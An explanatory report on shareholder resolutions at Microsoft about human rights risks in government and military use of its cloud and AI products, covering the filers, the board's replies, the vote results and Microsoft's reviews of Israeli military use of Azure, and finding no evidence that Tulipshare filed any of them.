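# Tulipshare and the shareholder resolution at Microsoft on AI and human rights

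## What is Tulipshare, and what is it on record as filing at Microsoft?

Tulipshare is a British investment platform that organizes small shareholders into campaigns to change how large listed companies behave. Its founder and chief executive, Antoine Argouges, says in City A.M.'s *Bottom-up ESG* that the business was incorporated in September 2020. TechRound reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, has regulated it since April 2021. One of its tools is the shareholder proposal, or resolution, a request that a shareholder puts to a vote at a company's annual meeting.

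Microsoft's shareholders have voted on several proposals about human rights. Some concern the countries where the company builds data centers. Others concern the militaries, police forces, immigration agencies and other government bodies that buy its cloud computing and artificial intelligence. The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, an order of Catholic sisters, filed the best-documented of these proposals.

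### How Tulipshare works

At launch, Tulipshare offered shares in only three companies, and customers could start with £1. FinTech Futures' *Tulipshare launches as world's first "activist investment platform"* lists the first campaign at each company: workers' rights at Amazon, plastic at Coca-Cola and the right to repair devices at Apple. Tulipshare would take a campaign to a shareholder meeting only after user backing reached a threshold. When the Apple campaign reached it, Argouges told FF News that the firm could now raise the issue at a shareholder meeting.

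A separate service lets investors pledge their shares to a campaign or a particular proposal. According to FF News, people who sign up receive updates on Tulipshare's talks with the company, a breakdown of the ballot, a timeline of key dates and guidance on how to vote. Investors who pledge their shares still have to cast their own votes.

Private Equity Wire reported that Tulipshare raised a $10.8 million seed round from Eurazeo, Speedinvest, Frst and the co-founders of the technology companies Zenly and Voodoo. Tulipshare was then looking to expand to the United States. All of this coverage dates from the firm's early years, so it doesn't establish whether the platform still takes customers or runs campaigns in December 2026.

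Tulipshare's proposal at Nike is a fair example of its method. According to Ethical Marketing News' *Tulipshare's Nike campaign escalates as activist investor files proposal for AGM*, Tulipshare asked Nike's board to oversee and publish a report on how well the company's supply chain management lives up to its equity goals and human rights commitments. It suggested that the report examine whether Nike's codes, guidance and contract terms work throughout the supply chain, and explain how Nike measures the risks of forced labor and wage theft. Tulipshare was asking for an assessment that outsiders could use, not for Nike to drop a supplier or raise a wage. Much of the human rights activism at Microsoft takes the same form.

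Tulipshare also wanted Nike to check its practice against the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a 2011 standard for how businesses should respect human rights. Under the principles, companies should carry out human rights due diligence, which means finding, preventing and addressing harm to human rights linked to their business. Companies that do business in conflict zones are expected to do more, which matters a good deal in the Microsoft case.

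### How a proposal gets to a vote

Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, requires a company to print a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends to all shareholders before the annual meeting. The filer pays nothing for the printing or mailing.

To qualify, a shareholder must have held one of the following without a break:

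- at least $2,000 of the company's stock for three years;
- at least $15,000 for two years;
- at least $25,000 for one year.

Shareholders cannot add their holdings together to reach these amounts, which constrains a platform built on very small stakes. A thousand customers with $20 each in Microsoft would together own $20,000 of stock, but none of them could file. Tulipshare, or a single larger investor working with it, would have to meet the requirement alone.

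The filer then sends the company a proposal of no more than 500 words, including the supporting argument, normally at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. Each person may submit only one proposal per meeting. The filer must also prove ownership, promise to keep the shares until the meeting and offer times to discuss the proposal with the company.

Many proposals stop at this stage. Sometimes the filer withdraws after reaching a deal with the company. The company can also try to exclude the proposal on one of 13 grounds in the rule, for instance that it concerns ordinary business or that the company has already carried out most of the proposal. To do so, the company must give the SEC its reasons, generally at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement.

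If the proposal survives, the company prints it, usually followed by an opposition statement giving the board's reasons for voting against it. The filer or a representative must present the proposal at the meeting. A proposal passes at Microsoft if it wins a majority of the votes cast, but proposals of this type are requests, so the board may lawfully decline to act on one that passes.

One shareholder, the lead filer, submits a proposal, and others can formally join as co-filers. A guide for Microsoft shareholders, *HOLD MICROSOFT TO ACCOUNT FOR IT'S REPORTED ROLE IN THE GAZA GENOCIDE*, describes co-filing as a way to show the company that concern is widespread, and invites readers to help set a record for the most co-filers on one resolution.

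### Who filed the resolutions at Microsoft

The available evidence does not show that Tulipshare led, co-filed or publicly supported any resolution at Microsoft on human rights, military work or AI. Microsoft names the main proponent of each shareholder proposal, and the proponents it names are other investors and advocacy groups. The table draws on Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024), Proposals 5 to 9 in its *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) and, for 2026, an investor notice from Investor Advocates for Social Justice, *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

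| Meeting | Subject of the proposal | Named filer | Co-filers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Risks of weapons development | Harrington Investments | None mentioned |
| 2024 | Data centers in countries with poor human rights records | Olga Bell Greenbaum D'Angelo, an individual shareholder | One, unnamed |
| 2024 | AI tools for oil and gas production | As You Sow | Yes, unnamed |
| 2024 | AI misinformation and disinformation | Arjuna Capital | Yes, unnamed |
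| 2024 | Sourcing of AI training data | National Legal and Policy Center | None mentioned |
| 2025 | Censorship risk in a European cybersecurity program | National Center for Public Policy Research | None mentioned |
| 2025 | Censorship risk in generative AI | Ridgeline Research, for American Conservative Values ETF | None mentioned |
| 2025 | Oversight of AI data usage | National Legal and Policy Center | None mentioned |
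| 2025 | Data centers in countries with poor human rights records | Mari Mennel-Bell, for Olga Bell Greenbaum D'Angelo | None mentioned |
| 2025 | Human rights due diligence on customers' use of AI and cloud services | Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary | Yes, unnamed |
| 2026 | Human rights due diligence, refiled | Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, Eastern American Area | 55 other shareholders |

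The filers fall into two camps. The National Center for Public Policy Research and the American Conservative Values ETF worry about the suppression of conservative or religious speech, while the sisters and their allies worry about surveillance and war. Both camps use the same rule to request a report from the board.

The evidence is weakest on the co-filers. Investor Advocates for Social Justice, a group that works with faith-based investors, says the 2025 due diligence proposal had 60 filers, who together held about $80 million of Microsoft stock. In 2026 the lead filer and 55 co-filers held more than $300 million. The co-filers that year include the Congregation of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace and some members of the Jewish Investor Network. Any shareholder who qualifies can co-file, so Tulipshare could in principle have joined either group. The obvious way to start checking would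 be to ask Microsoft's Corporate Secretary, who offers the proponents' addresses and shareholdings to any shareholder on request.

Excluded and withdrawn proposals are harder to trace because they never appear on the ballot. In late October 2025, a shareholder told other investors that Microsoft had left two proposals out of that year's proxy statement. Microsoft responded two days later in *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025). No evidence connects Tulipshare with either proposal.

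The resolution closest to the description of a Tulipshare filing on AI and sales to governments asked for an independent report on whether governmental customers' use of Microsoft's technology contributes to violations of privacy, civil and human rights. It won 20.43% of the vote. PRI's *Defense Customer Use of Microsoft Technology*, an entry in the resolution database of an international network of responsible investors, lists the type of filer as "Shareholder", which does not identify Tulipshare or anyone else. The resolution was not on the 2024 ballot, so the filer's name would have to come from another year's proxy statement. The sisters' later filings on a related subject do not show that they filed this one. Whether Tulipshare filed any resolution for the 2022 or 2023 meetings is still an open question.

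Whoever wrote that resolution, other investors had already raised the concern behind it at Microsoft in 2021, when Tulipshare had barely begun trading. They filed three proposals that year challenging the company's lobbying, its surveillance technologies and its contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement and other government agencies, according to Open MIC's *Shareholders Say Microsoft's Business Practices are Undermining Privacy*. One of the proposals compared Microsoft's public commitments on human rights with its conduct.

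### The rule that small filers depend on may go

In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the procedure described above. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave the role of shareholder proposals to state law and each company's governing documents. The public had until November 20 to comment, according to the campaign site Protect Shareholder Voice's *Don't Let the SEC Silence Shareholders!*. The proposal was still contested at the start of December, when the shareholder activist James McRitchie published *Lobby Day* (2026), with talking points for visits to members of Congress. *Lobby Day* urges them to oppose the rescission and cites evidence from several investor groups.

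The SEC's plan also covers proposals that a shareholder raises at the meeting without a place in the company's proxy materials. Most shareholders vote in advance by giving the company a proxy, an authorization to vote their shares. The SEC would let management use those proxies as it sees fit on such proposals in more circumstances, although shareholders could opt out for their own shares. If a small filer lost the right to space in the proxy statement and raised its proposal at the meeting anyway, management could vote a large block of other people's shares against the proposal.

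State law offers no ready substitute for the federal rule. Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, had gone more than 80 years without expressly addressing whether stockholders may put a nonbinding proposal in a company's proxy materials, because the federal rule largely settled the matter. *Delaware Gets into the Shareholder Proposal Game* (Hunter, 2026) reports that the lawyers' council that drafts most changes to Delaware's corporation law took up the question on November 9, 2026. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, however, so Delaware's decision would not directly govern it.

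Microsoft agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027, Holloway (2026) reported on September 23 in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*. The agreement settled a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that had filed proposals on AI data in 2024 and 2025. Mr. CorpGov (2026), in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*, notes that the group filed similar proposals at Procter & Gamble and Oracle. The sisters and their co-filers stand to benefit from the group's work, although their own requests to Microsoft are quite different.

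The 2026 resolution does not depend on the deal because it is already on the ballot for the December 8 meeting, the date given on Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* page. If the SEC adopts its plan, the commitment should still protect a small shareholder who wants a proposal on the 2027 ballot. After that, the shareholder would have to find a right to file in Washington law or Microsoft's bylaws, persuade the company to print the proposal voluntarily, or pay to solicit votes from other shareholders. Paying to solicit votes is realistic for a large fund, but mostly not for someone with $2,000 of stock or a platform whose customers can start with £1.

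## What did the resolution ask for, and how did Microsoft's board answer?

The resolution on governmental customers was Shareholder Proposal 4 at Microsoft's annual meeting on December 13, 2022. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2022* (2022) lists two investment firms, Boston Common Asset Management and Impact Investors, as the filers, and does not list Tulipshare. The request matches the one in PRI's database word for word.

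The filers called the proposal "Defense Customer Use of Microsoft Technology", while Microsoft listed it among the voting matters as a report on government use of its technology. Microsoft's title fits the request better because the filers asked about every government customer. But most of their argument was about the military, and the board replied only about the US military.

### What the filers asked for

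The request is a single sentence:

| Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|
| "the board commission an independent report" | Someone outside Microsoft would write the report. The filers did not say who, or how the board should choose. |
| "governmental customer use of Microsoft's technology, including defense contract use" | Any government body in any country, and any product, with or without AI. |
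| "does or can contribute to violations of privacy, civil and human rights" | Harm that has already happened and harm that could happen. |
| "conflicts with the policies and principles set forth in Microsoft's CSR Report" | Microsoft's own promises in its corporate social responsibility report. The filers added "other public disclosures", which would take in its human rights statement and AI principles. |

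The UN Guiding Principles give "contribute" a technical meaning. Under them, a company can cause a harm, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through its products or business relationships. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should help remedy it. One that is only directly linked should try to prevent or reduce the harm but is not required to remedy it. The filers did not mention the Guiding Principles, so they may have meant the word in its everyday sense. An assessor using the technical sense could find that Microsoft was directly linked to police abuses but did not contribute to them.

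The filers asked only for a report. They did not ask Microsoft to end a contract, stop selling to any customer, compensate anyone or change a policy. They also set no deadline and did not ask Microsoft to publish the report or consult the people affected, though these requirements would have made the report more useful to shareholders. The board could have met the request by commissioning a report and keeping it private.

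The filers also did not limit the cost or let Microsoft withhold proprietary information, whereas Harrington Investments did both in its weapons proposal on the same ballot. The board could easily have objected to these omissions, but it did not.

### The argument for a report

The filers wrote that Microsoft holds all its suppliers to standards on labor and human rights, yet military customers may use its technology in ways that conflict with its policies. Microsoft's principles for responsible AI did not cover every product and service in its military contracts.

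That last claim is true at least in a narrow sense, since AI principles do not obviously cover a product such as ordinary cloud storage. The board did not dispute it, but the filers gave no example of a military AI product that fell outside the principles, so they did not show how large the gap was.

The filers then listed four risks of military work: customers might turn Microsoft's technology into weapons, replace human decisions with AI, make warfare resemble a game, or carry out surveillance. They described no case of any of these. A year earlier, in a first version of the proposal, they had written that the government was already doing all four. The 2022 wording is more cautious and fits the evidence better, and it is enough to support a request about what "can" happen.

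The filers also linked the lack of standards to the mental health and suicide rates of service members, veterans, contractors and government staff. They cited no source for this link, and it is the weakest part of their case.

The filers cited two contracts as examples, one better supported than the other. One was for the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a combat headset based on Microsoft's HoloLens. The filers valued it at $21 billion without giving a source, and Harrington valued the same contract at $22 billion two pages later. The board did not contest the contract or its value.

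The other example was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a Defense Department cloud program that the filers called a "prospective" contract worth $10 billion over ten years. The department had canceled JEDI in July 2021, more than a year before the proxy statement came out. The filers' first version said the department had awarded Microsoft the contract. They had evidently updated the text, but the new wording was also out of date.

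The evidence of employee protest is much better. The Star's *Microsoft agrees to human rights review in deals with law enforcement, government* (2021) reports that employees circulated letters demanding that Microsoft abandon the headset deal, and had also raised concerns about its business with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Harrington's proposal quotes a 2019 letter in which workers said they "did not sign up to develop weapons". The filers argued, plausibly but without figures, that ignoring such concerns hurts morale, the quality of work and recruitment.

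The resolution's proponents also appealed to Microsoft's standing with investors. They said that about a third of professionally managed assets, or $17 trillion, were invested with sustainability in mind, and that responsible funds had more money in Microsoft than in any other company. The first figure came from a 2020 report and was two years old by the vote. Both points explain why shareholders might care about the subject, but they don't show whether governments were misusing the technology.

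### The board's reply

The board recommended a vote against the proposal. It wrote in its opposition statement that Microsoft had worked with the Defense Department for four decades and that its technology was used throughout the US military. The board said senior leaders had decided, while bidding for large military contracts, not to withhold technology from "institutions that we have elected in democracies". Microsoft had explained this decision to employees and in blog posts, so the board argued that outside analysis would not advance the interests of the company or its shareholders.

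This does not follow, because the filers wanted to know what happens once a customer has the product, and a blog post about why Microsoft sells to the military does not cover that.

The board then made three points. First, it committed Microsoft to keep supplying the US military with technology and expertise, because the country depends on the military for its defense. The filers had not asked Microsoft to stop selling to the military, though this would have been a good answer if they had. The board might have thought a report pointless if no finding could change the decision to sell, but a report could still have led Microsoft to change the terms of a contract, the design of a product or the training it gives a customer.

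The board's next point, about ethics, came closest to answering the proposal. The board said Microsoft would address the ethical problems of military technology by testifying before Congress and talking to the executive branch and the military. The company had shared its internal Responsible AI Standard and tools for assessing AI systems with military customers. The board reasoned that because the US military answers to civilian authorities, a supplier does more good by engaging with those authorities than by withholding its products.

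This argument has some merit, because Congress can investigate a military program in ways that a software supplier cannot. But sharing a standard with customers does not show whether they follow it, and the board did not claim that anyone had checked. The argument also depends on democratic control of the armed forces, so it offers little reassurance about governments that lack such control. The filers had asked about government customers and did not limit their request to the United States.

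Finally, the board accepted that some employees disagreed with the military work. It said Microsoft did not expect everyone to support every decision and would work with people who had concerns "to the extent feasible". This answers the filers' point about morale, but letting employees object does not help people under surveillance.

The board's reply does not contain the phrase "human rights" or the word "privacy". It does not discuss police forces, immigration agencies or foreign governments, and it cites no existing report on the same subject. It also does not mention that an outside law firm had been reviewing Microsoft's police and immigration business since March 2022, seven months before the proxy statement.

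The board could have written a more relevant reply. In Microsoft's *2023 Proxy Statement* (2023), it opposed a proposal on data centers by citing Microsoft's human rights due diligence and the UN Guiding Principles. It explained that Microsoft sometimes limits the risk in a country by excluding a technology, such as facial recognition, or a type of customer, such as law enforcement. Yet in the same document it answered a weapons proposal with almost the same text it had used in 2022. Shareholders therefore learned that Microsoft had a process for assessing human rights risks, but not whether it applied that process to military sales.

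The board did not raise the practical objection that Microsoft often cannot see what its customers do. After a later review of how the Israeli military used its products, the company acknowledged that it lacked "visibility into how customers use our software on their own servers", according to a shareholder proposal from IPJC (2026). An independent assessor in 2022 would have had the same problem, so the report would probably have had gaps on actual harm. The assessor could still have judged possible harm from product designs, contract terms and public information about each customer.

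### The proposal that shareholders withdrew in 2021

Impact Investors and Boston Common had first filed a version of the resolution in June 2021. Impact Investors was then the lead filer, acting for a couple whose trust held 177 Microsoft shares. That version covered all customers, not only governments.

Microsoft received the firms' proposal on June 15, one day after the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary had filed a similar one. Rule 14a-8 lets a company leave out a proposal that substantially duplicates an earlier one on the same ballot. Handy (2021), in *Shareholder Proposal Submitted by Laura and Peter Terpenning*, argued to the SEC on Microsoft's behalf that the rule applied. She said both sets of filers were worried about customers using Microsoft's products to violate human rights, and both wanted an independent report. Both proposals also named the same three contracts as examples: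 the Army headset, JEDI and Microsoft's work for ICE.

The two firms withdrew in August. In its withdrawal letter, Impact Investors noted that the proposals differed in some ways and urged the board to carry out both.

The sisters made a more specific request. They wanted an independent report on how effectively Microsoft applied its Human Rights Statement and related policies to high-risk products, contracts and relationships with government agencies. They asked Microsoft to publish the report and let civil society groups comment. In October 2021 Microsoft agreed to commission an independent review, and the sisters withdrew their proposal too, so neither proposal reached the 2021 ballot.

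When Microsoft announced the review it had agreed to, it said the review would not cover all of its existing contracts or lead to a general ban on sales to the public sector.

### What the independent review covered and found

Microsoft hired the law firm Foley Hoag, which worked on the assessment from March 2022 to April 2023. Foley Hoag's *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (2023) covers the cloud and AI products that Microsoft licenses to US police and immigration agencies, particularly their effects on people of color. The firm's team read company policies and internal documents, spent three days at Microsoft's headquarters and interviewed more than 50 people, including 11 senior Microsoft executives. Boston Common was one of the outside organizations that took part.

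The review excluded the military. Microsoft's executives had argued that including it would make the work too broad, since military sales come with their own regulations and specialized products. Foley Hoag discussed the decision with about 20 people from groups involved in the sisters' proposal, and many were disappointed. Some said that military and civilian uses of Microsoft's products were too closely connected to separate. The exclusion also meant that the review did not cover two of the three contracts that both sets of filers had named in 2021.

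Foley Hoag did not examine individual contracts either, because they were numerous and confidential. Its study therefore covers types of products and relationships, and contains little about what a particular agency did under a particular agreement.

Foley Hoag found no case in which Microsoft itself caused a human rights harm. Microsoft usually supplies a general platform on which others build their own software, and the firm thought this distance weakened Microsoft's responsibility. It compared a cloud platform to the parts of a bridge or the paper in a book, which people can misuse in ways the supplier never intended.

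Foley Hoag took a stricter view where Microsoft had helped build something for a specific customer. Its main example was the Domain Awareness System, a surveillance network of cameras and license plate readers that Microsoft developed with the New York Police Department. The firm concluded that, to the extent such a system enables abusive policing, Microsoft is directly linked to the harm and should work to reduce it. It did not think Microsoft had contributed to the harm, but called the question "a close one". A finding of contribution would have made Microsoft responsible for helping to repair the damage.

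Open MIC's *Microsoft’s 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector* disputes the judgment. Open MIC, which helped to develop the sisters' proposal, objects that Foley Hoag cited nothing from the B-Tech Project, a United Nations effort to apply the Guiding Principles to technology companies. B-Tech's guidance offers three considerations for deciding whether a company has contributed to harm:

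- how far its actions made the harmful use possible;
- how far its design or marketing encouraged that use;
- whether it knew, or should have known, of the risk and did nothing.

Open MIC has a stake in the outcome, but its criticism has some merit. Foley Hoag used a similar test from John Ruggie, who drafted the Guiding Principles, so the missing citations matter less than Open MIC suggests. But Ruggie's factors include whether a business enabled the harm, as well as whether it encouraged or motivated it. Foley Hoag ruled out encouragement and motivation, then treated enabling as only a direct link, with little explanation. Microsoft has a better defense on the third consideration because it had banned sales of facial recognition to US police and taken other steps to limit misuse.

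Foley Hoag made 23 recommendations. It advised Microsoft to refer to its human rights statement in government contracts and consult outside groups more often. It also advised the company to consider helping to repair harm when it had built a product for an agency and its responsibility was unclear. Open MIC supported the recommendations despite its objections to the analysis, and asked Microsoft to publish a timetable for carrying them out.

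### Whether the review met the 2022 request

Microsoft had first promised the review by late 2022, according to Open MIC, but did not publish it until June 2023. Shareholders therefore voted on Proposal 4 without seeing it. Even if it had come out on time, it would have covered only part of the request:

| What the filers asked for in 2022 | What the review supplied |
|---|---|
| An independent author | Yes. Microsoft paid for the work, but Foley Hoag kept its independence over research and content. |
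| All governmental customers | Only US police and immigration agencies. |
| Defense contracts | No. |
| Actual and possible harm | Both, in general terms, without examining any contract. |
| Conflicts with Microsoft's own policies | In part. Foley Hoag examined the policies and called them robust, but judged Microsoft's responsibility mainly under the UN Guiding Principles. |

Microsoft published the review, which went beyond what the resolution had requested. The review did not assess Microsoft's defense work, which took up most of the filers' argument. Foley Hoag suggested that Microsoft consider a separate assessment of its commercial relationships with military agencies and their effects on vulnerable communities. Eight months earlier, the board had told shareholders that a third-party assessment of that work was unnecessary.

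## How did shareholders vote, and what followed?

Microsoft's shareholders voted down the resolution on governmental customers by almost four to one on December 13, 2022. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2022), which reported the results to the SEC, lists 1,052,632,888 votes for the resolution, 4,099,222,359 against and 49,691,523 abstentions.

Support is the votes for a proposal divided by the votes for plus the votes against:

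1,052,632,888 ÷ (1,052,632,888 + 4,099,222,359) = 20.43%

Counting abstentions would lower the figure only slightly, to 20.24%. Brokers held about 1.2 billion shares for customers who sent no instructions, and they may not vote such shares on a proposal like this one. Holders of roughly another billion shares took no part in the meeting. Support was 14.1% of all shares that could have been voted.

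The resolution received the second-highest support of the six shareholder proposals on the ballot, behind one on tax transparency, which received 22.97%.

### Whether the filers could try again

Under Rule 14a-8, a company may leave out a proposal if shareholders voted on substantially the same subject in the past three calendar years and support was too low. The minimum depends on how many times they have voted on the subject in the past five calendar years:

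- 5% after one vote;
- 15% after two votes;
- 25% after three or more.

The versions that shareholders withdrew in 2021 don't count because they never reached a vote. The resolution therefore needed 5%, and it won 20.43%. That would still have cleared the 15% threshold if Microsoft had counted one earlier vote on a related subject. It would have been too low only if this had been the third vote.

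The two investment firms could have resubmitted their resolution in 2023, but it was not on the ballot that year or in 2024 or 2025. It is not clear why.

The proposal on weapons did come back. It won 10.52% of the vote in 2022, 15.19% in 2023 (according to Microsoft's *Form 8-K* for that year's meeting) and 15.26% in 2024. If the three votes count as one subject, the 2024 vote fell short of the required 25%, so Microsoft could exclude the proposal through 2027. It was not on the 2025 ballot, but Harrington Investments may have decided not to file it.

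### How the result compares with related votes

The 2024 figures in the table come from Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024), and the 2025 figures come from the final results Microsoft (2025) posted for investors.

| Year | Subject of the proposal | Main filer | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Government use of Microsoft's technology | Boston Common Asset Management and Impact Investors | 20.43% |
| 2022 | Development of products for the military | Harrington Investments | 10.52% |
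| 2024 | Risks of weapons development | Harrington Investments | 15.26% |
| 2024 | Data centers in countries with poor human rights records | Olga Bell Greenbaum D'Angelo | 32.03% |
| 2025 | Data centers in countries with poor human rights records | Mari Mennel-Bell, for Olga Bell Greenbaum D'Angelo | 27.48% |
| 2025 | Human rights due diligence on customers' use of AI and cloud services | Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary | 26.34% |

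Sources differ on who filed the 2024 proposal on data centers. *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, an investor briefing supporting the 2025 due diligence proposal, says the advocacy group Ekō did. Microsoft's proxy statement names D'Angelo and mentions one co-filer, so Ekō may have co-filed or helped behind the scenes.

The two 2022 votes make the best comparison because the same shareholders voted on both proposals on the same day. Both dealt with military work, but the one about privacy and human rights won nearly twice the support of the one about military products. The totals don't show why, but shareholders may have preferred its wider scope, or found a question about customers' conduct easier to support than one about whether Microsoft should be in the weapons business.

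Many large investors buy voting advice from firms known as proxy advisers. Glass Lewis (2024), one of the two largest, recommended voting for the weapons proposal in 2024, saying that more disclosure could help shareholders understand the financial and reputational risks of military work. It recommended voting against the data center proposal, which still won more than twice as much support as the weapons proposal.

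In 2025, Institutional Shareholder Services supported the due diligence proposal, while Glass Lewis, the other large proxy adviser, opposed it. GeekWire calls the support a rare endorsement for a first-time filing. It probably won the proposal some votes, but the published count doesn't show how many.

### What the percentages say about investors

All the proposals in the table called for a report, so an investor could vote in favor without believing that Microsoft had done wrong. Some supporters may believe that it has, while others may only want to know how exposed the company is to lawsuits or lost sales. Likewise, an investor who voted against may approve of the sales, or may dislike them but think Microsoft already discloses enough.

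Campaigners on each side interpreted the 2025 due diligence vote differently. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL, 2025) welcomed the result as a rejection of a proposal aligned with the movement to boycott Israel, and noted that more than 70% of voting shares had opposed it. Ekō, which supported the proposal, saw the vote as a sign of growing concern about Microsoft's contracts with Israel. The vote count does not establish either interpretation. The proposal's request covers customers everywhere and does not mention Israel, although Israeli military use is the main example in the argument for it.

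Support extended far beyond the people who filed the proposal. The filers together held about $80 million of stock, whereas the 1.34 billion shares voted in favor were worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Large institutions must have cast many of those votes on behalf of savers and pension holders, most of whom have never heard of the proposal. The 26.34% result therefore doesn't measure how many of the people with money in Microsoft supported it.

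The rise from 20.43% in 2022 to 26.34% in 2025 may not reflect a trend, because the two proposals had different wording and war broke out in Gaza between the votes. Support for the data center proposal fell from 33.57% in 2023 to 27.48% in 2025. Results can also vary widely for the same filer. The National Legal and Policy Center won 36.19% for a proposal on the sourcing of AI data in 2024 and 13.36% for one on AI data usage a year later.

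Broadridge, a company that handles shareholder voting, found that support for shareholder proposals across companies reached 27.9% in 2026 (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). The due diligence proposal came close to that level, and the 2022 resolution fell well below it. But the figure covers a later season and many other subjects, so it is only a rough guide to how unusual either result was.

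### Microsoft's reviews of Israeli military use

There is no public sign that Microsoft commissioned the report in response to the 2022 vote. The outside review of its police and immigration business came out six months later, but Microsoft had agreed to that review in 2021. Tulipshare is not known to have made any filing or statement on the matter after the vote. The 2025 briefing for investors says Microsoft had still not confirmed that it had carried out the assessment of its military business that Foley Hoag suggested in 2023.

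Microsoft's next reviews followed news reports. In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance. The military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, according to a later AP story in Fortune.

Employees were also raising concerns, and Microsoft (2025) published the results of a first review on May 15. The company and an unnamed outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft added that the review did not cover customers' own servers or the ministry's cloud services from other providers.

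Less than three months later, reporting by The Guardian cast doubt on that conclusion. On August 6, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, the newspaper reported that an Israeli intelligence unit, Unit 8200, had used Azure to store roughly 200 million hours of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The journalists drew on internal Microsoft documents and 11 sources. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling.

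On September 25, 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in a message titled *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the report. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith said Microsoft had disabled specific cloud storage and AI services for a unit in the ministry. The company kept its other business with the ministry, including cybersecurity work.

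Smith thanked The Guardian and said its sources had information that Microsoft could not reach because it does not read customers' content. The briefing for investors replies that The Guardian also relied on Microsoft's own documents, so some of the evidence was available to the first review. The second review, which relied on financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, found evidence once it had a specific allegation to check. Customer privacy therefore cannot fully explain why the first review found none.

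There is still a good reason for the privacy rule, since a hospital or newspaper that stores files on Azure would not want Microsoft to open them whenever someone made an accusation. But the rule also meant that Microsoft could not establish what the recordings contained or how the military used them. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* reports that nobody examined the contents of the military's data. The allegation that the calls helped the military choose targets remains unresolved.

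The briefing also questions Covington's independence, because the firm has long worked for Microsoft and Smith was once a partner there. The concern is reasonable, although Covington's findings undercut what Microsoft had told the public in May.

Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on June 4, 2026, according to a Guardian report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (2026). The factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* sets out five kinds of follow-up:

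- stronger checks before Microsoft signs national security contracts;
- a review of how it oversees security clearances in some foreign markets;
- periodic reviews of its acceptable use policies as circumstances change;
- clearer guidance for employees on those policies;
- more ways for employees to report concerns, including anonymously.

The first two are the most relevant to the 2022 resolution because they concern how Microsoft deals with governments. Investor Advocates for Social Justice objects that the measures have no deadlines and that the company does not mention remedy for the people affected. The objection about deadlines is nearly right, because the only date is for annual staff training on the new reporting channel. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* complains that Microsoft has not disclosed which services it suspended and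 which remain active.

The suspension may also have done little to stop the surveillance. Microsoft's summary cites public reporting that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud platform.

### The due diligence proposal

The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary had filed their proposal on July 1, 2025, after Microsoft's first review and five weeks before The Guardian's report on Unit 8200. They asked the board to publish a report on how well the company prevents, identifies and addresses misuse of its AI and cloud products that violates human rights or international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict.

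This request was more practical than the one in 2022. The earlier filers wanted to know whether governments' use of the technology contributed to violations, which Microsoft often cannot see. The sisters asked about Microsoft's own procedures, which it can examine without opening a customer's files. They also required publication and let the company limit the cost and omit proprietary information, but they did not ask for an independent author.

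The board opposed the proposal. *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (The National, 2025) quotes it as saying that Microsoft had a "longstanding robust human rights due diligence program" aligned with the UN Guiding Principles. The board also pointed to existing third-party evaluations. Unlike its reply in 2022, this one addressed the subject of the proposal. But the evaluation by Foley Hoag, one of the outside evaluators, had left out the military, and it was a poor reason to refuse another evaluation because it had found that Microsoft's staff usually had no formal procedure for spotting human rights risks.

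A month before the vote, Microsoft filed with the SEC a message to employees as additional material for the meeting. The company evidently thought the message was relevant to the shareholders' decision, but the filing doesn't show that the proposal prompted the message.

Shareholders voted on December 5, 2025, ten weeks after Microsoft had restricted the Israeli unit's services, so the 26.34% result cannot have caused the restriction. The filing of the proposal might have added to the pressure, but Microsoft traced the second review to The Guardian's article. The June 2026 measures came after the vote. Microsoft attributes them to Covington's suggestions and its own ideas, and lists shareholders, employees and members of the public among those who raised concerns in 2025. This is some evidence that investors had an influence, but it does not separate their influence from everyone else's.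 No similar evidence links the measures to the 2022 resolution.

The refiled proposal gives the wrong date for Microsoft's response to The Guardian's report. In the text from IPJC, the filers write that Microsoft confirmed The Guardian's claims in June 2026 and then terminated a contract with an Israeli military unit. Microsoft had announced both the finding and the restriction on September 25, 2025, the date it gives in its June 2026 summary. The error makes it seem that Microsoft acted six months after the shareholder vote. "Confirmed" is also too strong, since Microsoft said only that it had found evidence for parts of the report.

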